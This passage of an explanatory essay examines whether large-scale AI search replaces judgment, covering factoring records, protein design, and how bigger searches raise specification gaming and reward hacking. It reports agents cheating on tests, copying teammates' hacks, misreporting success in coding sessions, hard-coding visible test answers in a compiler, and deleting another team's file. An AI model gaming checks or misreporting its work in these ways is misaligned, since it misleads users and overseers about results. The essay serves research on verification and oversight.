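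Blumberg also thought the counterexample mostly showed that there are too many polynomials for people to check alone, which credits the discovery to the number of trials. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Tao's view seems more plausible, because a counterexample that is quick to check can still be hard to find in a space that large.

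### Factoring records

Some widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, or finding the two primes that multiply to give it. Hall points out in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that checking an answer takes one division. The largest number publicly factored from the RSA factoring challenge was 829 bits long from 2020 until September 2026, when the record rose to 862 bits. It rose again 16 days later, to 896 bits.

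Volume mattered a great deal here, but it was volume of calculation. The standard algorithm, the number field sieve, searches an enormous number of candidates for the few that split into small primes. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the 2020 factorization took about 2,700 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), including 2,450 for this sieving. By the usual formula for the algorithm's running time, factoring an 896-bit number takes nearly seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one.

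*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors, and ran it on otherwise idle machines. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that monitors factoring records, calls these records "faster engineering, not a math break", and estimates that the 2,048-bit keys in common use are still about 35 billion times harder to factor.

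It is unclear how much of the engineering was done by AI and how much by people. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors, which are enough to check the result, but doesn't describe how much guidance Claude needed or how many versions of the code it tried. It is also unclear whether the 862-bit record involved AI at all. Ivezic credits Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, while Hall reports that the work seemingly used no AI.

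### Designing proteins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2. The tests showed evidence of binding across five targets. The overall success rate was 11%, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

At an 11 percent success rate, a laboratory would need to test only 20 designs for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds, or 26 for a 95 percent chance. These numbers assume the same rate for every target, so a difficult target would need more. Even so, a search this small depends more on the quality of each design than on the number tested, as one would expect when each test requires making and assaying a protein.

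How much of that quality came from GPT-6.2 is unclear, because specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory. The 11 percent is therefore a success rate after selection, and many more designs could have been generated and rejected on the computer. A fair test would include laboratory trials of a random sample of GPT-6.2's own designs alongside the selected ones.

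Binding is also only an early step in developing a drug. If one binder in 1,000 became a useful drug, an 11 percent binding rate would mean about 9,000 designs per drug, and the expensive tests would all come after the binding test.

These results fit the ordering. The most impressive came in mathematics, engineering records followed where checking was trivial, and protein design produced a promising intermediate product. But companies choose which results to announce, and they have good reason to start where success is easy to demonstrate. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a test of dangerously advanced AI. This answers the objection that AI solves whichever famous problems turn out to be easy, but it doesn't help compare fields, since mathematicians named the problem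 and could check the answer.

### When experiments are scarce

An AI company that wants more attempts at a theorem can usually run more agents. In machine learning, testing ideas also requires chips, which are limited, so adding agents may not increase the number of trials. The LessWrong essay that described research taste as a multiplier on computing power was about this situation. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, similarly treats research effort as the rate of experiments multiplied by research taste. The rate depends on both coding labour and computing power, so once AI provides abundant coding labour, a lab needs more chips or better taste to go faster.

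Suppose an experiment takes one day to code and four days to run. Coding ten times as fast cuts the total from 5 days to 4.1, which speeds up research by 22 percent. Choosing experiments that are twice as informative doubles the speed of research.

Even a weak ability to pick promising ideas is valuable when experiments are scarce. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas whose values follow a bell curve, and enough computing power to test ten of them exactly. If it picks ten at random, the best will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the ten are instead picked by a judge who can identify the better of two ideas 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the judge's ratings and true value, the best will average about 2.27. Matching that with random picks would take 53 tests, or about five times as much computing power.

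With enough computing power to test 500 of the ideas, the same judge provides an increase of only about 1.7 times. If there is enough to test all 1,000, the judge adds nothing, because experiments have replaced the judge's taste.

The conclusion reverses if the number of ideas grows with the number of experiments. If a language model writes 100 ideas for every experiment the lab can run, having the judge choose among them helps as much as multiplying computing power by about five at 10 experiments, and by nearly nine at 100. So being able to run more experiments makes judgment less important when good ideas are scarce, but more important when a lab has far more ideas than it can test. Language models seem likely to put labs in the second situation.

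The best model on TASTE agreed with experts 60 percent of the time. A model that could predict results that well would already be useful for choosing large training runs.

Running more experiments may also produce better taste, because judges learn from seeing which of their predictions come true, and they find out sooner when experiments are fast. It takes about 200 pairs of results, or 400 runs, to tell a judge who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is guessing. That many runs would take about 33 hours at five minutes each on one processor, but about 33 years at one large run a month. A lab that can test ideas quickly can therefore measure and train taste in a way that a lab with only slow experiments can't.

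Evidence is mixed on whether feedback from experiments improves AI models' research judgment. The agents in *The Little Scientist* made a prediction before every attempt and got no better at predicting as a run went on, so feedback within a single project may not be enough. Across generations of models, though, Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier, which reflects skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, has risen quickly. Training on the results of past research may explain part of that rise, but better general reasoning would also raise the multiplier.

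The main doubt about automating machine-learning research early is whether judgment learned from small experiments holds for large ones. Anthropic's agents found a method on small models that brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and a judge trained on thousands of five-minute runs could be wrong about large models in the same way. If so, running many trials could replace expert judgment in small experiments, while the final choices before a very expensive training run would need that judgment for longer.

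### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

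If they are right, the gap between the top and bottom of the table should widen for a while. Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can score and run as many attempts as they can afford. Neither approach works well for judging whether a policy is wise. Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from a similar observation. He argues that methods like those behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

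The two views differ on how much of AI research can be tested this way. Researchers can easily measure whether a change lowers error on held-out text, but it is harder to tell whether a new direction will still matter in a year. The choice of direction may account for much of the difference between an average research programme and a great one.

Alignment research includes both experimental and conceptual work. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, look for side effects and try again, and Anthropic's agents have already done useful work of this kind. Conceptual questions include which ways of losing control of an AI system are worth worrying about, and whether a set of test results justifies deploying it. Where neither an experiment nor a formal proof can settle a question, people have to read the arguments and think. Their record of reaching agreement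 that way, in philosophy or in predicting the future, is not encouraging.

This suggests that AI will automate both empirical alignment work and capabilities research before conceptual alignment work. Capabilities research has plenty of scores to aim at, and a company can eventually see whether its product sells. The gap is worrying because a failed capabilities experiment usually wastes money and time, while a mistaken argument that a very powerful system is safe might not leave a chance to try again.

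An optimist can reply that the empirical work will help with the rest. Researchers could test ways of judging arguments on questions with known answers, then use the best ones on open questions.

The boundary is also less clear than the argument requires. Suppose the bakery buys a second softness gauge, which always reads twice as high as the first. Repeating the measurements will only confirm both readings. Someone has to realise that one of the gauges is measuring the crust, which is a conceptual step in the middle of an experiment. An AI system that could do only the measurable part would be a poor experimenter. But once an AI system suggests this explanation, the bakery can test it by cutting off the crust and measuring again. It is therefore more useful to distinguish ideas by how people check them than by the kind of thinking that produced them.

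Omissions are harder to check. If an AI reviewer points out a gap in a safety argument, a person can judge whether the gap is real, but they have no comparable way to test a report that nothing is missing. Asking a thousand copies of the same model may not help, since they may all miss the same thing.

### What would refute the ordering

The most direct test would be to give the same model a set of open mathematical problems not chosen for being easy, with the same hints, once with 100 agents and once with 10,000. If both groups solved about the same number, mathematics might still be automated first, but the number of attempts would not be the reason. It would also help to run a third group of 100 agents for long enough to use as many tokens in total as the 10,000.

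Early success in a field ranked low would also count against the ordering. Suppose that within a few years, experts who don't know the source regularly prefer AI-written policy research to the best human work, and its predictions also hold up better, while protein design still depends on specialists. The quality of the verifier would then matter much less than assumed in the table. Hall and Myers's result on the design of political science studies is an early hint of this, but their result on the choice of questions is not.

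In medicine, if AI-designed drugs began to pass Phase II trials far more often while companies used the same laboratory tests, better candidates would have made up for the tests' poor validity. In machine learning, if experiments became ten times cheaper and human experts increased their lead over models given the same computing budget, it would be hard to argue that running more experiments can replace good judgment about which ones to run.

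A long failure on one famous problem would prove much less. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets recently put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50 percent, up from 5 percent a week earlier. If the problem is still open in 2028, the most likely explanation will be that the chance of success per attempt was too low for any budget to overcome, which can happen even in a field with a perfect verifier.

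## Does more search make specification gaming more likely?

A larger search is more likely to include an attempt that games the test. That attempt does harm only if the verifier ranks it first and its true performance is lower than that of the solution a smaller search would have chosen.

### Whether a gamed solution appears

If each try has an independent probability g of gaming the test, the chance that at least one of n tries games it is 1 − (1 − g)^n. If g is 0.1 percent, a gamed solution appears in 1 percent of searches with 10 tries, 63 percent with 1,000, and 99 percent with 5,000.

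Current models often cheat more than that. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). If every run carried the model's average risk, the chances of at least one cheat would be as follows.

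| Model | One run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model's disposition to cheat matters a lot in a small search. Astra would need about 123 runs to be as likely to cheat at least once as Gemini 3.8 Flash is in one run. Over 1,000 runs, even Astra would almost certainly cheat at least once.

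But more runs make cheating more likely only on tasks where the model sometimes cheats, so an average rate can mislead here, as it did with success rates on software bugs. Astra's 0.8 percent could mean that it cheats in 0.8 percent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, 100 runs on a random scenario would include a cheat only about 4 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in the first.

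Some cheats do damage even if nobody selects them, so what matters is the chance that they appear at all. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Agents also misbehave in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. At that rate, 35 sessions give an even chance of at least one case. Misleading a user about unfinished work isn't quite the same as gaming a score, so this figure is only a rough guide to g.

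### When agents copy each other's cheats

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but agents in a large search often share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty. The rate was 94 percent among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

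Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw it still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat started a new task with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen only an empty record.

Copying can't produce the first cheat, so it barely changes the chance that one appears, but it increases the number that follow. Suppose agents work one after another, each has a 0.1 percent chance of inventing a cheat, and every agent after the first cheat has a 94 percent chance of copying it. On average, about 5 percent of tries will be gamed in a search of 100 tries, and about 75 percent in a search of 5,000. If the tries were independent, the share would stay at 0.1 percent however long the search ran.

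This example assumes that every later agent sees the cheat and believes it was accepted. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw only its neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

### Forecasting rare cheats

A very small g is hard to measure. If a developer watches 900 runs and sees no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.33 percent, at a 95 percent confidence limit. At that rate, a search of 90,000 tries would contain about 300 cheats.

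In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small sample by measuring each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never occurs. A model might refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Among many prompts, most of the risk usually comes from the few with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest probabilities rise with the number of prompts.

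They found that if p is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, −log p tends to shrink as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts has a chance of 1 in 10^8, and the riskiest of 100 has a chance of 1 in 10^6, so the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 340. The method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

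In tests on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents, forecasts based on samples of 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the true risk for 90,000 prompts 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones.

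A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an estimate that rough is still much better than knowing only that 900 runs went well. The method is less reliable for a large search because it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the sample, and agents that learn from their scores or copy each other violate this assumption. A developer also has to know what behaviour to look for, and Anthropic's researchers had predicted none of the four ways their agents gamed the weak-to-strong task.

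### Selection by a pass-or-fail test

Suppose each try passes honestly with probability h and passes by gaming with probability g, and the search stops at the first pass. The chance that this pass is gamed is g/(g + h), however many tries it took. A longer search is more likely to return a gamed solution only because it is more likely to return any solution, and the chance of an honest one rises in the same proportion.

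The model's tendency to cheat therefore matters however many tries the search makes. If honest tries pass 20 percent of the time and every cheat passes, a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of tries will have gamed 4 percent of the solutions it returns, and a model that cheats in 62.8 percent of tries will have gamed 89 percent.

Across a set of tasks, however, the gamed share does rise with the number of tries per task (n), because more tries add passes on hard tasks, where gaming is more common. Suppose each try has a 0.1 percent chance of passing by gaming (g) on every task, while its chance of passing honestly (h) is 20 percent on the easy half and 0.01 percent on the hard half. About 0.5 percent of passes on easy tasks will be gamed, compared with 91 percent on hard ones. With one try per task, nearly all passes are on easy tasks, and 1 percent of all passes are gamed. With 1,000 tries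 per task, the search passes on all the easy tasks and two thirds of the hard ones, and 37 percent of its solutions are gamed.

So a late pass is more suspect than an early one. In this example, a pass after the hundredth try is almost certainly on a hard task, which makes it about ten times as likely to be gamed as honest.

### Selection by an open-ended score

Many searches maximise a score with no natural ceiling, such as the bakery's softness reading. If a gamed try outscores every honest one, as the wet paste did, the search returns it whenever it appears. The chance of that is 63 percent with 1,000 tries and 99 percent with 5,000.

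When some tries game the test, a large search can do worse than a small one. Suppose the true values of honest tries follow a bell curve and the test scores them exactly, but a fraction g = 0.1 percent of tries are gamed. Gamed tries have only average true value but always outscore every honest try. Measured from the average, the winner's expected true value after n tries is then (1 − g)^n times the expected maximum of n honest draws. It peaks at about 2.28 standard deviations at around 130 tries. By 1,000 tries it falls to 1.19, about what five tries would give, and by 5,000 it is close to zero.

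More search can also protect against gaming, if honest solutions can sometimes beat the gamed solution's high score. Suppose the gamed solution always scores two standard deviations above the honest average, a score that about one honest try in 44 beats. The chance that the gamed solution wins peaks at 1.6 percent, with around 43 tries, and then shrinks to almost nothing as the search finds better honest solutions. Search is most vulnerable when gamed solutions can score higher than any honest one.

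### Light and heavy tails in the error

The line between gamed and honest tries is often blurry. Each try's score is its true value plus an error, so the search favours tries with high true values and tries whose errors raise their scores. Whether more search keeps improving the winner's true value depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a good loaf has a true value of 1 and a bad one has a true value of 0. To get the same score, the bad loaf needs an error larger by 1. The table lists how many times more likely the good loaf is than the bad one to get each score, for errors with three kinds of tail.

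| Score | Bell curve | Exponential (Laplace) | Heavy, with a tail index of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 245 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | about 300 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

If scoring errors follow a bell curve, the evidence of quality keeps getting stronger as scores rise. If the errors have exponential tails, the evidence stops getting stronger. If they have heavy tails, it gradually disappears, because an error of 20 is nearly as likely as an error of 19.

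*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the two extremes. If the error is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, demanding ever higher scores raises average true value without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than true value's, average true value falls back to where it started. This is worse than the winner's curse, which still leaves the winner better than average.

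During training, developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This penalty doesn't guarantee safety, because if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no drift and without any gain in true value.

Running many trials is more attractive when the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, as in venture capital, but less attractive when the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed. If both tails are equally heavy, the searcher still gains, because a sizeable share of the very high scores will come from ideas that are in fact very valuable.

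The formula in Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, covers every shape of error. Rank all possible tries by score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of those at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. A try at rank u wins if the other n − 1 all rank below it, so the expected true value of the best of n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) moves towards the very top of the ranking. With 64 tries, about half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of scores. More search can therefore reduce true performance only if Q turns downwards somewhere, and the harm shows up once the search is large enough to reach that part of the ranking. A fault confined to the top 0.1 percent of scores is nearly invisible in a search of 10 tries and dominates one of 5,000.

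The usual checks on a verifier miss such faults because they average over all scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the verifier picked the better of two candidates nearly 83 percent of the time, yet a larger search reduced true performance. The verifier's errors in this group of simulations followed a bell curve but varied more for bad candidates than for good ones, so the most extreme scores went mostly to bad candidates.

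### Right and wrong answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same danger for questions with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If right answers have the higher average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong side catches up when n is about

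exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

The crossover depends heavily on the difference in spread. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is larger by 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 tries. At a difference of 0.3 it comes at about 260, and at 0.2, about 270,000. The formula is rough and ignores how common right answers are, but it shows why a search can look safe at every size tested and fail at a larger one.

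Yano and colleagues tested this with the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues collected for their study of repeated sampling. They scored the answers with several reward models (models trained to rate responses). Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for a reversal are common.

Actual reversals were rarer in the data that Gui and colleagues examined, which covered 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. All six were on programming problems. In one, accuracy peaked at two tries and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. In three others, it fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The other 59 combinations may have needed more than 32 tries to reach a fault.

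*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known curves showing such reversals to a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used an imperfect reward model to pick the best of n responses. True quality first rose and then fell as n grew. Language models have changed a great deal since then, but the same mathematics of selection still applies to them.

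### Visible tests and hidden tests

Coding agents are a more current example, because they usually revise a program until it passes a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the held-out tests, which checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a held-out test might join them, group the results and filter the groups.

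Zhao and colleagues measure gaming as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those with over 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

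Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew. The search method had a less consistent effect. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the gap was largest with autoresearch, which keeps the highest-scoring version so far. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, it was largest with AIDE, which branches out from the best program so far. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with every method. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

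In one run, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Early in the search, it wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table because it had the higher visible score, so continuing the search reduced the score on the hidden tests from 43 percent to zero.

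Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together, so a good deal of the gap may come from incompetence rather than gaming. If a program handles each feature correctly 95 percent of the time and its bugs are unrelated, it will pass only 77 percent of tests that combine five features, an 18-point gap without any gaming. Weaker programmers would have larger gaps for the same reason, as the weaker models did.

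Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. They let the agents see tests that combined features, while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could already do the work but had lacked a reason to. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, which suggests the agents couldn't do the work. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

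The effect of more search depends on which explanation is right, though the difference may not matter to a user who receives a broken program, since the visible score was misleading either way. Selection does not favour a flawed solution over a real one if both pass every visible test, but it does favour cheating when cheating scores higher, as with the lookup table.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

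Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into a verifier used to choose a robot's actions. A model turned camera images and an instruction in everyday language into robot movements. At each step it proposed n short sequences of movements, a simulator serving as the verifier predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted mix of progress and safety. The whole experiment took place in simulation, so they could also check the actual result of each choice. They either added errors of about 10 centimetres to the verifier's predicted positions of objects or made its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

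In one group of tasks, which tested safety around people, the share of runs with the verifier that finished the task safely fell from 82 percent with 30 proposals to 70 percent with 75, and the share with a safety violation rose from 10 to 18 percent. The drop in safe completions, from 41 out of 50 to 35, isn't statistically significant, and Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed the effect.

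Over all 60 cases, the imperfect verifiers still helped. Going from one proposal to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, while a perfect verifier would have raised it to 49.8 percent. Violations fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for a perfect verifier. So the imperfect verifiers delivered about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

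Individual choices give better evidence that larger searches find more of a verifier's mistakes. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions with 75 proposals each and applied a rule that selects only from proposals the verifier predicts to be safe. The rule selected an unsafe proposal in 95 decisions when applied to the first five proposals, and in 161 when applied to all 75. Some of the increase may have come from decisions in which the verifier predicted that none of the first five were safe, because the researchers left those out of the five-proposal count. No rule based only on the verifier's predictions can remove these errors, because the verifier predicted that the unsafe choices were safe.

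Large searches may also tend to have worse verifiers. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that verdicts generally mean less when they are easier to get and more frequent. A person's judgment is close to what people want but takes a lot of effort to get, while a model's confidence in its own actions takes almost none and only indirectly reflects success. Anyone who wants 10,000 verdicts will be tempted to use the kind that is easy to get. Formal proof is an exception, because a proof checker is easy to run and very hard to fool.

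### When the tries also train the model

So far the model has stayed the same while the number of tries has grown. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many tries, a verifier accepts some of them, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. Training therefore changes g and h as the search goes on, which removes the protection that a pass-or-fail test gave.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. Suppose training raises the share of answers the verifier accepts from 50 to 60 percent, while the share of accepted answers that are gamed rises from 10 to 30 percent. The reward goes up, but correct answers fall from 45 to 42 percent of all answers.

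They identify two effects that determine whether the gamed share grows. First, learning from gamed answers makes the model more likely to produce them, and this effect strengthens as their number grows. Second, what the model learns from correct answers can make gaming more or less likely. For example, if writing at greater length makes answers more likely to be correct, learning to do so may also make padded answers more likely. If this second effect works against gaming strongly enough, the gamed share shrinks.

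A developer can't tell from the training record alone whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are gamed. Moya and colleagues proved that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, training produces the same record in both cases. More tries only add to that record, so they don't help. The proof covers an idealised kind of training, but it is hard to see how real training could avoid the problem, since a verifier's verdicts contain no information about which of them are wrong, and developers need some other check to find out.

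In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the quality of the verifier matters. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model, the verifier, to check each answer against a list of criteria. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83 percent of medical criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent.

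At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the model had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three panel members. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. The verifiers differed by nine points in average agreement, but by the end of training, the share of new credit that was undeserved was at least three times as high with the weak verifier. Two larger models trained with the weak verifier followed the same pattern.

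The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

A strong verifier couldn't make up for flaws in the criteria. Judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who rated the answers without the list preferred the original model's. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, and few penalised it for being wrong or long-winded. The trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise.

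## How can overseers check a result chosen from thousands of attempts?

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate results, of which 1 percent are sound. A checker passes 95 percent of the sound ones and only 2 percent of the unsound ones. It will pass 95 sound results and 198 unsound ones, so only about a third of the results that pass are sound. Unsound candidates outnumber sound ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate lets many of them through.

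If a second check has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, it passes about 90 of the sound results and 4 of the unsound ones. About 96 percent of the results that pass both checks are then sound. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 293 results that passed the first and adds nothing.

Even a small overlap limits what further checks can do. If one in ten of the unsound results that passed the first check would pass every check, 79 percent of the survivors are sound after two checks and 81 percent after three. A fourth check lowers the share slightly, because by then it rejects a larger fraction of the sound results than of the unsound ones.

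Running more trials can also make review harder. If the search had produced 100,000 candidates but still only 100 sound ones, fewer than 5 percent of those that passed the first check would be sound.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, and Thomas Bloom keeps a database of which ones are still open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 of the problems marked open. The AI first checked its own answers, and human experts then graded the ones it marked as possibly correct.

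| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the AI flagged as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers the experts could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions by the AI | 5 |

The experts graded about 15 answers for each one that settled the intended question, and 40 for each new solution. It was harder to decide whether an answer addressed what Erdős had meant, and whether someone had already published it, than to find errors in the proofs. Fifty answers correctly proved the wrong statement, because a loosely worded conjecture can have a reading that is trivial to prove.

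Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an existing proof without crediting it. Within a week of posting their paper, they reclassified one of their new solutions as a rediscovery, which left five new ones. The November notes count only four. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

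A formal proof checker would have caught the 137 wrong answers, but not the 50 that proved something else or the eight that were old. People can prevent an AI from proving something else by fixing the exact statement before the search begins. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* does this for 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, and an AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom had picked the 68 for their interest and difficulty, so this success rate isn't comparable with the earlier one, but fixing the statements first and checking the proofs in Lean needs far less expert time per answer.

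### Using a test once

Outside mathematics, overseers usually have to rely on data. The simplest safeguard is a held-out test that nobody uses until the search is over. For example, *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) let an automated search change its hypotheses, code and data freely, then froze the selected methods and evaluated them once on held-out data. Because the test played no part in choosing the winner, the number of earlier trials doesn't change the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points for a score of 80 percent on 1,000 questions.

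Overseers can check the winner on a held-out test, but this works only if the test lacks the flaws that the search exploited. The shortcuts that Anthropic's agents found in the weak-to-strong data worked just as well on examples the agents had never seen. Reusing a held-out test also makes it less reliable. If the winner does badly and the team revises it, the next score on the same test partly reflects selection.

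### Answering many queries with one test

Statisticians have found ways to make one hidden test last longer by limiting how much each answer reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, a program that stands between the searcher and the hidden data:

1. The searcher submits a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the hidden data.
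2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, which the searcher already knew.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added.
4. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Gradient Flow's *3 ideas to add to your data science toolkit* reprints a short version of the program by Moritz Hardt, one of its inventors. With 10,000 examples, the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and two scores count as "close" if they are within about three points of each other. If a model scores 82 percent in training and 81 on the hidden data, the program returns 82, but if the training score is 95 and the hidden score is still 81, it returns a number near 81. The searcher learns that the second model has overfitted, but almost nothing about which examples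 it got wrong.

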